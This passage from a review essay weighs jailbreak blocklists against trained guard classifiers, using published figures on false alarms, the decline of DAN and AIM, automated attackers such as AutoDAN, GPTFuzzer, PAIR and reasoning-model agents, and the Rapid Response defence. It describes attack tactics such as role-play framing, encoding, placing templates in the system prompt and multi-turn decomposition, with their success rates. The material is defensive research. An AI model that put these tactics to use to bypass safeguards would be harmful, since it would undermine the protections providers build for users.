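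The problem persisted in several later tests. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on 113 harmless prompts that each contained three trigger words. ProtectAI v2 flagged 53.9 percent of the prompts, Lakera Guard 58.5 percent, and Prompt Guard 2 11.5 percent. Removing the trigger words cut Prompt Guard 2's rate to 1.7 percent, which is strong evidence that it was reacting to those words. Lakera Guard still flagged 47.7 percent, so something else about the prompts must have caused most of its false alarms.

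Training the main model to resist attacks can create the same bias. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) reports tests of two such methods, StruQ and SecAlign, on 61 harmless texts containing trigger words. Models trained with StruQ refused about 70 percent of the texts, including documentation on how to ignore whitespace when comparing two versions of a file. Models trained with SecAlign refused at most 6.7 percent of ordinary texts but 45 to 65 percent of those about security.

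Some newer guards do much better. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that its own guard, LLaDA-Guard, flagged none of the NotInject prompts, and that Llama Guard 4 flagged three prompts, each with three trigger words. Another guard, Granite, flagged 1.8 percent of prompts with one trigger word and 10.6 percent of those with three. XSTest contains harmless questions with violent-sounding words, such as how to "kill" a computer process. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports a false-positive rate of 4.8 percent for its guard on XSTest. A faster successor, described in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026), reached 4.0 percent.

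These rates apply to prompts that researchers chose for being difficult, so a provider can't multiply them by its total traffic to estimate false alarms. The test sets are also too small to confirm the very low rates that a busy service needs. A guard that flags none of 339 harmless prompts could still wrongly flag nearly 0.9 percent of prompts of that kind. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 0.1 percent, the provider would need to test about 3,000 harmless prompts without a false alarm.

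Text that quotes a jailbreak is even harder to classify, because it does contain the template. Corll collected 2,386 security documents, such as reports that discuss attacks. The small classifier flagged 51.9 percent of them, and Prompt Guard 2 flagged 21.3 percent. Exact matching doesn't solve this, since a researcher who asks for an analysis of DAN may paste in the same words as someone who wants to use it. To tell them apart, a filter has to consider what the user wants the model to do with the text.

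### What to do with a flagged prompt

If a provider refuses every flagged prompt, each false alarm becomes a failed request. Akinrele and Gowda suggest refusing only near-certain matches and sending doubtful ones to a slower, more accurate check, which can clear false alarms. In the example with a 1 percent false-positive rate, the first detector flags 10,987 of the million prompts. At GPT-4o's speed in Li and Liu's test, checking only the flagged prompts would take about 24 hours of processing time, compared with nearly 2,200 hours for the full million. The second check can't catch jailbreaks that the first detector missed, because it runs only on flagged prompts.

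Piet and colleagues propose showing suspected new jailbreaks to human analysts, who could also add confirmed templates to the list. Users can't wait for that review, so the provider still has to decide whether to answer before it is finished.

A provider can also change a matching prompt instead of blocking it. According to LiteLLM's documentation, *Vigil Guard*, a different product from Vigil, can return a sanitised version of a model's instructions to outside tools, which LiteLLM then uses instead of the original. A provider that stores templates with an empty slot could similarly remove the matched template from a prompt and pass on only the payload. The model could then answer a harmless question, and a harmful one would reach it without the wording meant to bypass its safeguards. This works only if the software can tell where the template ends and the payload begins. One method Peng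 and colleagues tested leaves the prompt intact and adds text at the end to counteract the jailbreak.

A provider can also use weak matches as evidence about the sender. Munirathinam's tool counts the prompts from each source that score just below the threshold and lowers the threshold for a source that sends many of them. In one test, the normal threshold was 0.7. After ten prompts scoring 0.65, the tool blocked an eleventh from the same source that scored 0.63, but let through a prompt with the same score from another source. Lowering the threshold makes it harder to find a prompt that gets through by trial and error, but if many people share an account, one person's probing makes the filter stricter for the others.

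## Checking that the listed templates stop working

The most basic test of a block is to replay the listed templates with harmful requests in their slots and count how many still get answers. Even with exact matching, where every stored template matches itself, a replay can reveal faults, such as a filter that checks one route into the model and misses another. A provider that relies on a classifier or on safety training has to test the listed templates to find out whether they still work.

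A template's measured success rate depends on the judge that decides which answers are harmful. *JailbreakBench* (2024), a public benchmark for attacks and defences, compared six automatic judges with the majority verdict of three experts on 300 prompts and responses. The judge it adopted, a general model called Llama-3-70B, missed 5.5 percent of the harmful answers. Llama Guard, a model built for safety checks, missed 60.9 percent, so a tester using it could record a success rate of about 39 percent for a template that worked every time. A judge that looked for fixed phrases counted 64.2 percent of the harmless responses as jailbreaks.

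Repeating each test also matters. The benchmark used settings that made its models give the same answer each time, but chat products usually vary their answers, so a user who gets a refusal can try again.

### Early results for DAN, AIM and Claude

In spring 2023 Liu and colleagues tried four versions of DAN on ChatGPT, asking 40 questions five times each, for 200 attempts per version. DAN 5.0 succeeded 93 times, DAN 7.0 196 times, DAN 8.6 197 times and DAN 9.0, the newest, all 200 times. They attributed the older versions' weaker results to OpenAI, which they said had noticed these patterns and begun to ban them.

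The raw counts understate the contrast. ChatGPT had no working restrictions on two of the eight topics, political campaigning and government decision-making, so 50 of every 200 attempts succeeded whatever the prompt. On the other six topics, DAN 5.0 succeeded in 43 of 150 attempts (29 percent) and DAN 9.0 in all 150.

It is much less certain that bans caused the difference. Liu and colleagues had no results for DAN 5.0 from when it was new, and it may never have worked as well as its successors. They also give the same creation date, February 25, for versions 5.0, 7.0 and 8.6. That could be the day someone uploaded all three to the website, but if OpenAI was banning old versions, the bans had barely affected 7.0 and 8.6. DAN 9.0 was about seven weeks old when they finished collecting prompts, and no ban had stopped it either.

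The results for a persona template called "Always Intelligent and Machiavellian" (AIM) come closer to a before-and-after comparison. In the tests by Wei and colleagues, AIM succeeded on 75 percent of harmful requests against GPT-4 and 97 percent against GPT-3.5 Turbo. The following year, *JailbreakBench* tested AIM on later versions of both models, and the template failed on all 100 requests. The two studies used different requests and judges, but that could hardly explain so large a drop.

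*JailbreakBench* says OpenAI had "likely" patched AIM because it was so popular. Better safety training in general could have had the same effect, and the figures don't show which explanation is right. AIM also failed completely against Meta's Llama-2, but that may be because the model is cautious in general. It refused more than 60 percent of the benchmark's harmless requests.

The clearest evidence that a filter can stop a known template comes from Vicuna, an open model against which AIM still succeeded 90 percent of the time. A perplexity filter did not change that rate. Erase-and-Check, which deletes words from the end of a prompt and has Llama Guard inspect each shortened version, cut it to 1 percent without making Vicuna itself any less vulnerable.

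The three models that refused the AIM template every time were still vulnerable to other attacks. One attack, which combined a different hand-tuned template with a string found by automated search, succeeded on 93 percent of requests against GPT-3.5, 90 percent against Llama-2 and 78 percent against GPT-4.

Claude v1.3, which Anthropic had apparently trained to refuse harmful role-play, shows the same split. Wei and colleagues tried four templates from JailbreakChat on it. Three failed on all 32 harmful requests and the fourth succeeded on about three, although the paper's text gives zero for role-play attacks as a group. An attack combining Base64 encoding with restrictions on how the model could phrase its answer succeeded on 84 percent of the same requests. On a second set of 317 requests, which the researchers had not seen while designing their attacks, the combined attack succeeded on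 89 percent and the AIM template succeeded on none.

A template that always fails in one part of the prompt may work in another. A fourth JailbreakChat template, Evil Confidant, failed on every request when Wei and colleagues put it in the user's message to GPT-4. It succeeded on 53 percent of requests when they put it in the system prompt, which developers who build on the model can write. A provider that tests its listed templates only through the chat window would miss the attacks that work through the system prompt.

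### What companies test now

AI companies publish a system card with each major model, describing its safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test of "known jailbreaks", a fixed set of prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity. OpenAI had attacker models write these prompts, with instructions to jailbreak its earlier models, rather than using the templates that people share online. Half of the prompts come from an attacker that supplied none of Astra's training data. OpenAI reports high refusal rates for Astra and lower ones for its two predecessors.

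The test covers the model alone, without the classifiers that OpenAI runs around it in production. A blocklist in front of the model could therefore stop all these prompts without changing the score. The card also mentions regression testing, in which OpenAI checks that jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing still fail. That is much closer to replaying a list. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a similar routine for reported jailbreaks, in which the company reproduces each one, mitigates it and tests it again.

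Anthropic treats public jailbreaks as a separate threat. One of its risk reports has a section on publicly known, highly effective universal jailbreaks, with evidence about their availability and remediation.

Professional testers who attack these models seem to assume that providers block the best-known prompts. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, drew on public jailbreaks for the tests reported in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). In most cases it took the idea behind a prompt and wrote a new version, because it expected providers to have patched exact texts that circulate widely. The report gives this expectation as a reason for the test design, not as a finding, but it comes from experienced testers and fits what happened to AIM.

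### Public prompts on models that nobody guards

A provider can block only prompts that pass through its own service. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the provider's filters, so protection has to come from the model's training or from software that the user adds.

In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) gathered 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources, along with some they had written themselves, and ran them on six open-weight models on a local machine. With no added defence, Gemma 4, DeepSeek-r1, OLMo-3.1 and Qwen 3.6 refused all 100, while Phi-4 answered 24 and Granite 4.1 answered 56. Old public prompts can therefore still be useful to an attacker who picks a vulnerable model.

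The researchers then added defences. SmoothLLM changes random characters in ten copies of the prompt and takes a majority vote on the answers. Self-Denoised Smoothing hides some of the words and has the model fill the gaps, while Semantic Smoothing rewords the prompt. Both also end with a vote. The table shows attack success rates for these three defences and two others, Erase-and-Check and a perplexity filter.

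| Defence | Phi-4 | Granite 4.1 | Average of six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 56% | 13.3% |
| SmoothLLM | 38% | 49% | 15.2% |
| Erase-and-Check | 20% | 43% | 13.2% |
| Self-Denoised Smoothing | 36% | 28% | 10.7% |
| Semantic Smoothing | 32% | 62.5% | 16.0% |
| Perplexity filter | 11% | 52% | 11.5% |

The perplexity detector flagged none of 3,000 records, 346 of which were successful jailbreaks. The records come from 600 prompt-model pairs, each run at five thresholds, so far fewer than 346 of the successes are distinct. The detector still missed all of them, which matches what Alon and Kamfonas found with their 23 hand-written prompts.

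The smaller differences in the table are less reliable. With no defence, Gemma 4 answered none of the prompts, but it answered 5 percent with the perplexity filter. A filter that only removes prompts can't make a model answer more of them, so the increase must come from variation between runs or errors by the automatic judge. The rise for Phi-4 under SmoothLLM would occur by chance about 3 times in 100, but one or two such results are unsurprising with this many comparisons. Granite's fall from 56 to 28 percent under Self-Denoised Smoothing is too large to dismiss in this way.

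The study provides only limited evidence against blocklists, because none of its defences compares a prompt with a list of known templates. Most of these defences came out of work on attacks like GCG, where the harmful addition is a fragile string at the end of the prompt. A role-play scenario stays intact when a few letters are changed or the prompt is faithfully reworded. A list of the 100 prompts would have stopped every exact copy, at least until the person running the model disabled the blocklist.

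The four models that refused everything also show how easily a tester could attribute failures to a block that would have happened without it. If someone put a blocklist in front of Qwen 3.6 and replayed these 100 prompts, all would fail, just as they did with no blocklist. To measure the block's effect, the tester has to run the same prompts with it switched off as well, using a model on which at least some of them work.

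A perfect score on the single prompts did not carry over to attacks spread over several turns. Pratap and colleagues also split harmful requests into harmless-looking steps over four turns of conversation. These attacks succeeded 5 percent of the time against OLMo-3.1, 21 percent against Gemma 4, 34.9 percent against Qwen 3.6 and 75.7 percent against DeepSeek-r1. A sixth defence, which monitored whole conversations, was running throughout. Across all six models, it flagged a slightly smaller share of the successful jailbreaks (12.1 percent) than of the other conversations (15.1 percent).

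### How a score can rise without a safer model

If a replay finds no successes, the provider knows, within a margin of error, that these texts, with these payloads and by this route, no longer work on this version of its system. No successes in 100 attempts, for example, is compatible with a true success rate of about 3 percent. The result is still useful to a provider worried about casual users who copy prompts from a website.

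A high score on the listed templates is little evidence that a model will resist new prompts, and a score that rises over time may be no better. The provider has the list, so it can store the prompts or train on them until the score is perfect, without fixing any other weakness. The score can also mislead if every test uses the same few dozen harmful requests, because a classifier can learn to recognise those requests and pass without learning anything about the templates. Testers should therefore put new requests in the templates.

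A less obvious reason is how people choose the prompts. Imagine two models that each fail on a random tenth of all jailbreak prompts. A tester collects prompts that jailbreak the older model and runs them on both. The older model refuses none of them and the newer one refuses 90 percent, though on a fresh sample both would refuse 90 percent. Real models share many weaknesses, so the false improvement would be smaller, but any collection of prompts that worked on last year's models will overstate how much this year's models have improved. Public lists are such collections, because people share prompts that have just worked for them.

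OpenAI acknowledges in the Astra card that earlier models are expected to score lower because the prompts were meant to beat them. Using an attacker that played no part in training solves the first problem, since Astra can't have learned that attacker's prompts, but not the second, because the attacker was also aiming at older models. In a separate account of Astra's safeguards, OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5 percent of requests in its cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI also chose those prompts to beat earlier models, that choice accounts for some of the gap.

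The GPT-5.6 card reports scores on two prompt injection tests, which show how much results on known and newer attacks can differ. One test uses known attacks on connectors (links to outside services), and the other uses stronger attacks in much the same format, aimed at search and other tools. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the score rose from 0.649 to 0.971 on the known attacks, but only from 0.423 to 0.568 on the stronger ones. The model did improve, but anyone who saw only the first test would have badly overestimated how much. GPT-5.6 Sol later scored 1.000 on the known attacks and 0.910 on the stronger ones, and by September OpenAI had retired both tests as too easy for its recent models.

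## Testing the block against readable prompts written by machines

The argument against blocking needs evidence that machines can write many readable jailbreaks that work, and that these differ enough from known ones to get past the provider's matching method.

### AutoDAN

GCG, the gibberish attack, swaps tokens anywhere in a fixed-length string. Changing an early word can ruin the sense of everything after it, so the search rarely produces readable text. Zhu and colleagues designed AutoDAN to generate text from left to right, one token at a time, as a language model does.

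AutoDAN picks each token both to make the target model more likely to begin an obedient answer and to keep the text fluent. It uses a rough estimate to narrow the vocabulary to candidates that do well on both goals, then ranks them with an exact calculation. The attack goal largely determines the choice when many words would be fluent, as after "by", but fluency determines it when there is almost only one fluent continuation, such as "ing" after "by inject".

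The calculation needs access to a model's internals, so the researchers ran it on open models. In their main test, AutoDAN generated a passage to add to the end of 25 harmful requests, and the researchers tried the same passage on 25 others. They also set a perplexity filter to flag 10 percent of ordinary user prompts.

On Vicuna-7B, GCG succeeded on 96.4 percent of the new requests without the filter and on none with it. AutoDAN succeeded on 88 percent either way. Its passages were more predictable than ordinary user prompts, with an average perplexity of 12 compared with a median of 126. To push AutoDAN's success below 60 percent, the filter would have had to flag more than 90 percent of ordinary prompts.

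The researchers then tried passages written using Vicuna-7B on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through Microsoft's Azure service, which filters both prompts and answers. AutoDAN succeeded 58.9 percent of the time on GPT-3.5 and 28.9 percent on GPT-4, compared with 12.8 percent and zero for GCG. These rates are somewhat too high, because the researchers counted any answer that didn't open with a stock refusal as a success. They checked by hand and found that this method overstated success by 15 percent on GPT-3.5 and 9 percent on GPT-4.

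Azure's input filter stopped 20.6 percent of AutoDAN's prompts but only 10 percent of GCG's. Readable wording helped AutoDAN against the models, but it may also have made the prompts easier for a harmful-content filter to recognise.

AutoDAN generated its prompts without human jailbreaks as examples, yet many of them used tactics that people already use. Some set the request in a fictional city, a foreign language or computer code. Others added detailed instructions about format. Zhu and colleagues connect these tactics with the two causes that Wei and colleagues proposed, mismatched generalisation and competing objectives. Since AutoDAN produced the same tactics without examples, there may be fewer effective tactics than ways to word them.

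The AutoDAN experiments include perplexity filters and Azure's own filters, but no blocklist and no classifier trained on AutoDAN's output, so they don't settle whether either would stop its prompts. Each passage AutoDAN generates works for many requests, so a provider that found one could list it like any manual template. The case against blocklists therefore depends on the attacker being able to run AutoDAN again and get a passage the provider's matcher doesn't recognize.

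### Rewriting the templates people share

An approach that needs fewer resources starts with existing jailbreaks. *GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) adapted fuzzing, in which software testers feed a program altered inputs to see which ones break it. It began with 77 human-written templates. A language model altered them by inventing a new scenario in the same style, merging two templates, or lengthening, shortening or rephrasing one. GPTFUZZER tested each new template on the target model with harmful questions and kept those that worked to alter in the next round.

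The most important results for a provider concern templates that no longer work. In one example, a template that had succeeded on an older version of ChatGPT failed on its replacement, then succeeded again after the researchers added new text before it. They also started the program with only the three templates that had failed on all 100 of their questions against ChatGPT, and it produced a template that succeeded on every question.

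Meta's Llama-2-7B was much harder to attack, and for 46 of the 100 questions, none of the 77 human templates worked. Starting from the five best templates, the program succeeded on all 46, using about 22 queries per question on average. Starting only from templates that had failed on every question, it still succeeded on 21 of the 46 within a limit of 500 queries per question.

These results weigh against patching templates by training the model to refuse them, but they are weaker evidence against matching text. The revived ChatGPT template still contained the whole original, so a provider that hashed the original's sentences would have caught it. Yu and colleagues dismiss blocklists as hard to keep complete and likely to block legitimate templates, but their main experiments include neither a blocklist nor a guard. They also acknowledge that their templates "often share analogous expressions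 or structures" and that finding new patterns of attack remains difficult.

Much of the fuzzer's success seems to come from its use of feedback. The researchers also had ChatGPT rewrite the best human template five times without learning from the target's answers. These rewrites did about as well as human templates, and all five together succeeded on fewer than 20 percent of questions on the Llama-2 models. The fuzzer's five best templates succeeded on around 80 percent even on the largest Llama-2 model. However, an attacker facing a blocklist may not need a stronger template, because a rewrite that works as well as the original is enough if it gets past the list.

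*TURBOFUZZLLM* (Goel, Wu and colleagues, 2025) made the search more efficient, mainly by abandoning unpromising templates early and adding new kinds of alteration. It succeeded on 98 percent of 200 harmful requests to GPT-4o, compared with 28 percent for GPTFuzzer, with a budget averaging 20 queries per request. TURBOFUZZLLM used about 20 queries per jailbreak, compared with 73 for GPTFuzzer. Its templates then worked on 97 percent of 100 requests not used in the search.

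The GPT-4o run produced 38 working templates, and the best five covered 92 percent of the new requests. A provider that obtained them could add all 38 to its blocklist in minutes, though that would not stop the next run. One of the program's alterations inserts fixed instructions that rule out common ways of refusing, and without it success fell from 98 to 69 percent. Exact matching might catch many of these variants until the attacker reworded the instructions. The study's main comparisons count working templates but don't measure how much they differ, and they test models without an added guard.

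### Prompts written for a single request

The fuzzers produce templates, which a provider can at least store. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced PAIR, an attack that writes a new prompt for each request. An attacker model proposes a prompt, the target model answers, and a judge decides whether the answer is harmful. If the answer isn't harmful, the attacker model reads the exchange and tries again. PAIR needs no access to the target model's internals.

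The table gives PAIR's results on 100 harmful requests, with a limit of 90 queries per request. The last column shows the average success rate of ten popular human templates from JailbreakChat.

| Target | PAIR success | Queries per success | Average human template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 88% | 10.0 | 56% |
| Gemini Pro | 73% | 23.5 | 17% |
| GPT-3.5 | 51% | 33.0 | 20% |
| GPT-4 | 48% | 23.7 | 3% |
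| Llama-2-7B | 4% | 56.0 | 0% |
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 3% | 13.7 | 0% |
| Claude 2.1 | 0% | – | 0% |

The comparison favours PAIR, which could try up to 90 prompts on a request while each human template got one chance. Even so, its 48 percent success rate against GPT-4 shows that a model could resist popular templates and still answer new prompts. The Claude and Llama-2 models resisted both kinds of prompt. PAIR's successful jailbreaks of Vicuna took 34 seconds and cost less than three cents on average. GCG needed about 256,000 queries per request.

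PAIR's prompts often work on models other than the one they were written for. Of those that succeeded on GPT-4, 65 percent also succeeded on GPT-3.5. Hong and colleagues found that PAIR's prompts could do better on a new target than on the original, probably because the original target was more capable or more cautious.

A list of templates has little to match here, because each prompt is built around its payload. But PAIR's variety is also limited, because its designers instructed the attacker model to use one of three approaches: logical argument, an appeal to authority or role-play. Their main results include no guard and no measure of how much the prompts differed.

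*Papillon* (2024), which combines fuzzing with prompts tailored to each question, was tested against a guard. It starts without any human templates, has a language model invent a role or a scene for each question, and then adapts the ones that work. The paper reports success on 80 percent of questions against GPT-4, with about 27 queries per success, and on 90 percent against GPT-3.5. With Llama Guard in place, both rates fell to 64 percent. Adding SmoothLLM, the defence that scrambles characters, lowered them to 52 percent for GPT-4 and 58 percent for GPT-3.5.

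Llama Guard is a general filter for harmful content, and it did badly in *JailbreakBench*'s comparison of judges. The test therefore shows that readable prompts often got past an early, off-the-shelf guard, but not how well they would have worked against one trained on similar attacks.

Some later attackers work without feedback. *Jailbreak Mimicry* (2025) describes a model fine-tuned to hide requests in stories, which succeeded on 81 percent of 200 requests with one prompt each. The same prompts did much worse against Gemini 2.5 Flash. The wording changes with each request, but every prompt relies on a narrative.

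### Reasoning models as attackers

PAIR's target sees each prompt in isolation. In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) let the attacker talk with the target for ten turns. The attackers were four reasoning models, which plan in hidden notes before they write. Each received a harmful goal and instructions that included persuasion strategies, then worked without supervision. The researchers used 70 goals and nine target models. Three language models, two of which were also targets, scored the answers from 0 to 5, reserving a 5 for detailed guidance that a layperson could follow.

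The study's headline success rate is 97.14 percent, which means that 68 of the 70 goals earned a 5 in at least one of the 36 pairings of attacker and target. A person with one attacker and one target should expect less. The results by target count a goal as achieved if any of the four attackers managed it:

| Target | Goals achieved |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.4% |
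| Qwen3 30B | 71.4% |
| GPT-4o | 61.4% |
| o4-mini | 34.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 2.9% |

The choice of attacker mattered almost as much. DeepSeek-R1 achieved 90 percent of the goals on at least one target, while Qwen3 235B achieved 12.9 percent, largely because its messages kept revealing its plan to the targets. Hagendorff and colleagues call the method inexpensive but give no price.

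Two control experiments suggest that the conversations and the attackers' reasoning ability both contributed to the attacks' success. When the researchers gave the goals directly to the targets, even DeepSeek-V3 gave top-scoring answers to only about 4 percent of them. When they used DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, as the attacker on a sample of goals, only 4 of 900 answers scored a 5.

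This is strong evidence that automation has removed much of the labour from jailbreaking, but the ideas still came mostly from people. Briefly telling the attackers to jailbreak the target, without further guidance, did not seem to work. With guidance, they used flattery or rapport in 84.75 percent of their messages, an educational or research setting in 68.56 percent and a hypothetical setting in 65.67 percent. Hagendorff and colleagues found that the strategies, which all fit into ten categories, largely matched those in the instructions, with "little additional creativity".

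No separate guard model monitored the conversations, but the researchers tested a simple defence. They attached a fixed reminder to every incoming message, telling the target to refuse if any earlier message had sought harmful material. With the reminder in place and DeepSeek-R1 attacking on ten of the goals, 5 of 900 messages drew a top-scoring answer. The researchers did not measure how many harmless requests the reminder would cause a model to refuse.

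### Results on models from 2026

*ADVERSA* (2026) reports conversations between an attacker model and three newer targets. The attacker jailbroke Claude Opus 4.6 in two of five conversations, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 in one of five each. These samples are too small to rank the models, since two successes in five are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 5 to 85 percent. Three of the four jailbreaks worked on the first message, and the same academic framing succeeded against both Claude and Gemini.

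*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) reports a far larger test. Franco used open-weight models without safety training to attack Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with up to 7,826 harmful requests. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the answer harmful.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
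|---|---|---|---|
| Search through many branching rewrites | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| PAIR | 7.66% | 4.70% | not run |
| One persuasive rewrite, no feedback | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Fixed techniques, including DAN-style role-play | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |

The last row pools six techniques that don't adapt to the target, including Base64, ciphers and splitting a request into parts. Franco tried each technique separately on every request and counted attempts rather than requests, which makes the rate look lower. But even if all 80 successes against Opus 4.8 had involved different requests, the six techniques together would have succeeded on only 1.0 percent of requests, compared with 8.52 percent for the branching search.

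Familiar jailbreak techniques have almost stopped working on these models, but prompts rewritten by machines still succeed, usually within one or two revisions. This is the clearest sign that both sides of the argument can be partly right. The results don't show that a blocklist stopped the familiar techniques, since safety training could have done so.

Part of the apparent progress against PAIR since 2023 could come from stricter judging. In Franco's PAIR test against Opus 4.8, the judges confirmed only 15.5 percent of the successes that the attack's own scorer had flagged. Without the judges, PAIR's success rate would have been about 49 percent. That is almost the same as the rate Chao and colleagues published for GPT-4 in 2023, although they used a different judge from Franco's scorer.

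The rise from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 is also hard to interpret, because Franco used a newer attacker model on Fable 5.1. Fable 5's low success rate in the branching search partly reflects how often it gave no reply. It responded to 56.1 percent of attempts, compared with 91.0 percent for Opus 4.8, and among attempts that got a response, the success rates were nearly equal (9.7 and 10.1 percent). A filter may have caused some of the missing replies, but it is hard to distinguish a filter's effect from the model's when testing from outside the service.

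### How many variants, how readable and how different

Strong evidence shows that machines can write large numbers of working jailbreaks. In *Jailbreak-Zero*, Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) have a language model propose between 1,000 and 10,000 prompts at once, with no human strategies in its instructions, and keep those that work on a small stand-in model. They report success rates of 99.5 percent against GPT-4o and 96.0 percent against Claude 3.5. PAIR reached 39.0 and 3.0 percent on the same models.

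Generating prompts by machine still has practical limits when the target is well defended. *Papillon* puts the cost of attacking GPT-4 with ten questions at about $22.55 using GPTFuzzer and $11.78 using PAIR, with success on three of the ten. Franco gave up running PAIR against Fable 5.1 because of the cost. Repeated attempts also give the provider a chance to notice the attack, and Yu and colleagues warn that a service may block an attacker who sends queries too often.

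Machines can write readable jailbreak prompts. AutoDAN's prompts have low perplexity, and human readers have compared Papillon's directly with handwritten ones. Thirty volunteers rated 50 prompts of each kind for naturalness on a five-point scale, and Papillon's averaged 4.60 while the handwritten ones averaged 3.66. A filter that looks for odd language would be more likely to block the handwritten prompts.

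Variety is much less certain, and most of these studies hardly measure it. Hu and colleagues do. They count a successful prompt as unique only if its word sequences overlap with those of each earlier one by less than a set threshold. They also group 1,000 successful prompts by meaning and count the distinct topics.

Neither measure settles whether the prompts would escape a blocklist. Two paraphrases of one template can share few word sequences and still have similar embeddings, so the uniqueness test shows that the prompts would escape exact matching but not that they would escape a filter that compares meanings. The topic count doesn't show that the templates differ, because a change of topic may alter only the payload. A thousand harmful topics could all use the same role-play scenario.

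Hu and colleagues also explain that an attack may become repetitive because the easiest way to raise its success rate is to rely on one very effective strategy. They had to remove similar examples from the attacking model's training data to stop it from overusing a few strategies. Someone who wants only a high success rate has no reason to do that, so their prompts would be more alike and easier to catch.

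However, they also report that the method remains effective after the target model has been safety-trained to fix the weaknesses found in an earlier round. If the new prompts had merely repeated the old ones, that training should have stopped most of them. But safety training changes the model itself, and a separate classifier trained on the same prompts might generalise better or worse.

The guards in these tests were also weaker than those a large provider can now use. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* reports that most of its 28 jailbreaks do not defeat current production classifiers. Those jailbreaks use fixed templates, so the result doesn't directly apply to prompts that a machine rewrites after each refusal. It does show that success against a model with no guard, or one behind an early version of Llama Guard, doesn't reliably predict success against a modern service.

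The counterargument is therefore right about any list that matches exact or nearly exact text, because a machine can produce working prompts that the list doesn't cover. It remains unproven against blocks that match by meaning or use a trained classifier. To test it directly, a defender could build a block from some of an attack program's successful prompts and measure how many of the program's later prompts get through. The defender could also use a language model to write variants of those prompts before building the block.

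## Extending the block from one example to its whole class

Defenders, like attackers, can use a language model to reword a jailbreak. Peng and colleagues built a method on this idea in November 2024. When a provider catches a successful jailbreak, a language model writes many similar ones, a step the researchers call proliferation, and the provider trains its guard on all of them. Automated attack programs search for new jailbreaks, whereas proliferation imitates one the provider already has.

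### How Rapid Response works

In its strongest form, the method has four steps:

1. The provider notices a jailbreak that has worked. Peng and colleagues assume that a slower check can find it after the user has received the answer.
2. A language model reads the jailbreak, summarises its strategy and applies that strategy to a different harmful request. In the main experiments, Llama-3.1-70B made 1,000 attempts for each strategy.
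3. The provider retrains its guard on the original jailbreaks, the imitations and an equal number of harmless prompts. The harmless prompts came from WildChat, an open collection of queries that people have sent to ChatGPT.
4. The provider sets the guard's threshold to keep the system's old refusal rate. Otherwise the guard could catch more jailbreaks simply by flagging more of everything.

The second step needs a model that will write jailbreaks, and Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) report in *Rapid Poison* that GPT and Claude models refuse. The imitations also vary in quality. In one case the generator was supposed to write a request for help making a bomb, but it wrote a request for help building a device that warns a community of an emergency. A guard trained on that prompt learns to flag the jailbreak's wording around a fairly harmless question, which may not matter if the provider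 wants to block the template whatever its payload.

To test the method, the researchers built a benchmark called RapidResponseBench from six attack strategies. For each strategy they also made a variant that the guard never saw in training.

| Strategy | How it works | Unseen variant |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | A language model rewrites the request until it succeeds | Adds translated words, stray characters and misspellings |
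| ReNeLLM | Hides the request in a task, such as completing a table or a program | Hides it in a paragraph to complete |
| Skeleton Key | Asks the model to attach a warning instead of refusing | Also asks it to open with agreement |
| Many-shot | Fills a long prompt with examples of a model complying | Uses more examples |
| Crescendo | Leads up to the request over several turns | Encodes the user's messages |
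| Cipher | Encodes the request | Uses a different code |

Each strategy was run on three separate sets of 100 harmful requests: one to produce training examples, one to test the guard on the same strategy, and one to test it on the variant. Keeping the sets separate makes it harder for the guard to pass by recognising the requests instead of the strategy. The targets were GPT-4o and two smaller open models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, each with Llama Guard 2 checking its input.

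After retraining on one example of each strategy, the guard cut attack success by an average of 99.6 percent on the same strategies and 93.6 percent on the unseen variants. These are relative reductions, so an attack that used to work 40 percent of the time would work about 0.2 percent of the time after a 99.6 percent cut, or about 2.6 percent after a 93.6 percent cut.

### Five ways to use the same examples

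Peng and colleagues compared five methods, including retraining the guard, that all used the same jailbreaks and imitations. In another method, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to write a regular expression for each jailbreak and imitation, and revised any that matched a known harmless prompt. A third method trained a simple classifier on embeddings. The last two did not retrain the guard. One showed it the five most similar known attacks alongside each new prompt, and the other added counteracting text to the prompt.

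Given one example of each strategy, regular expressions and the retrained guard both reduced attack success on those strategies more than 15-fold. On unseen variants, the regular expressions and the embedding classifier lost much more of their effect than the retrained guard did. The added text sometimes worked better on variants than on the original strategies, but attack success was lowest with the retrained guard on both.

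The argument against blocking therefore seems to hold for patterns but, on this benchmark, not for trained guards. PAIR, which uses no fixed template, is the most relevant of the six strategies. The averages combine it with five strategies that rely more on a fixed device, so they could hide a weaker result on any of the six.

All five methods made the system refuse more of the harmless WildChat prompts, and the retrained guard added the fewest refusals. Peng and colleagues point out that part of the guard's advantage may come from having trained on other WildChat prompts. WildChat is also an easy test of false alarms. The researchers used a version from which two moderation tools had removed inappropriate queries, so it probably contains few harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks.

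### How much the imitations help

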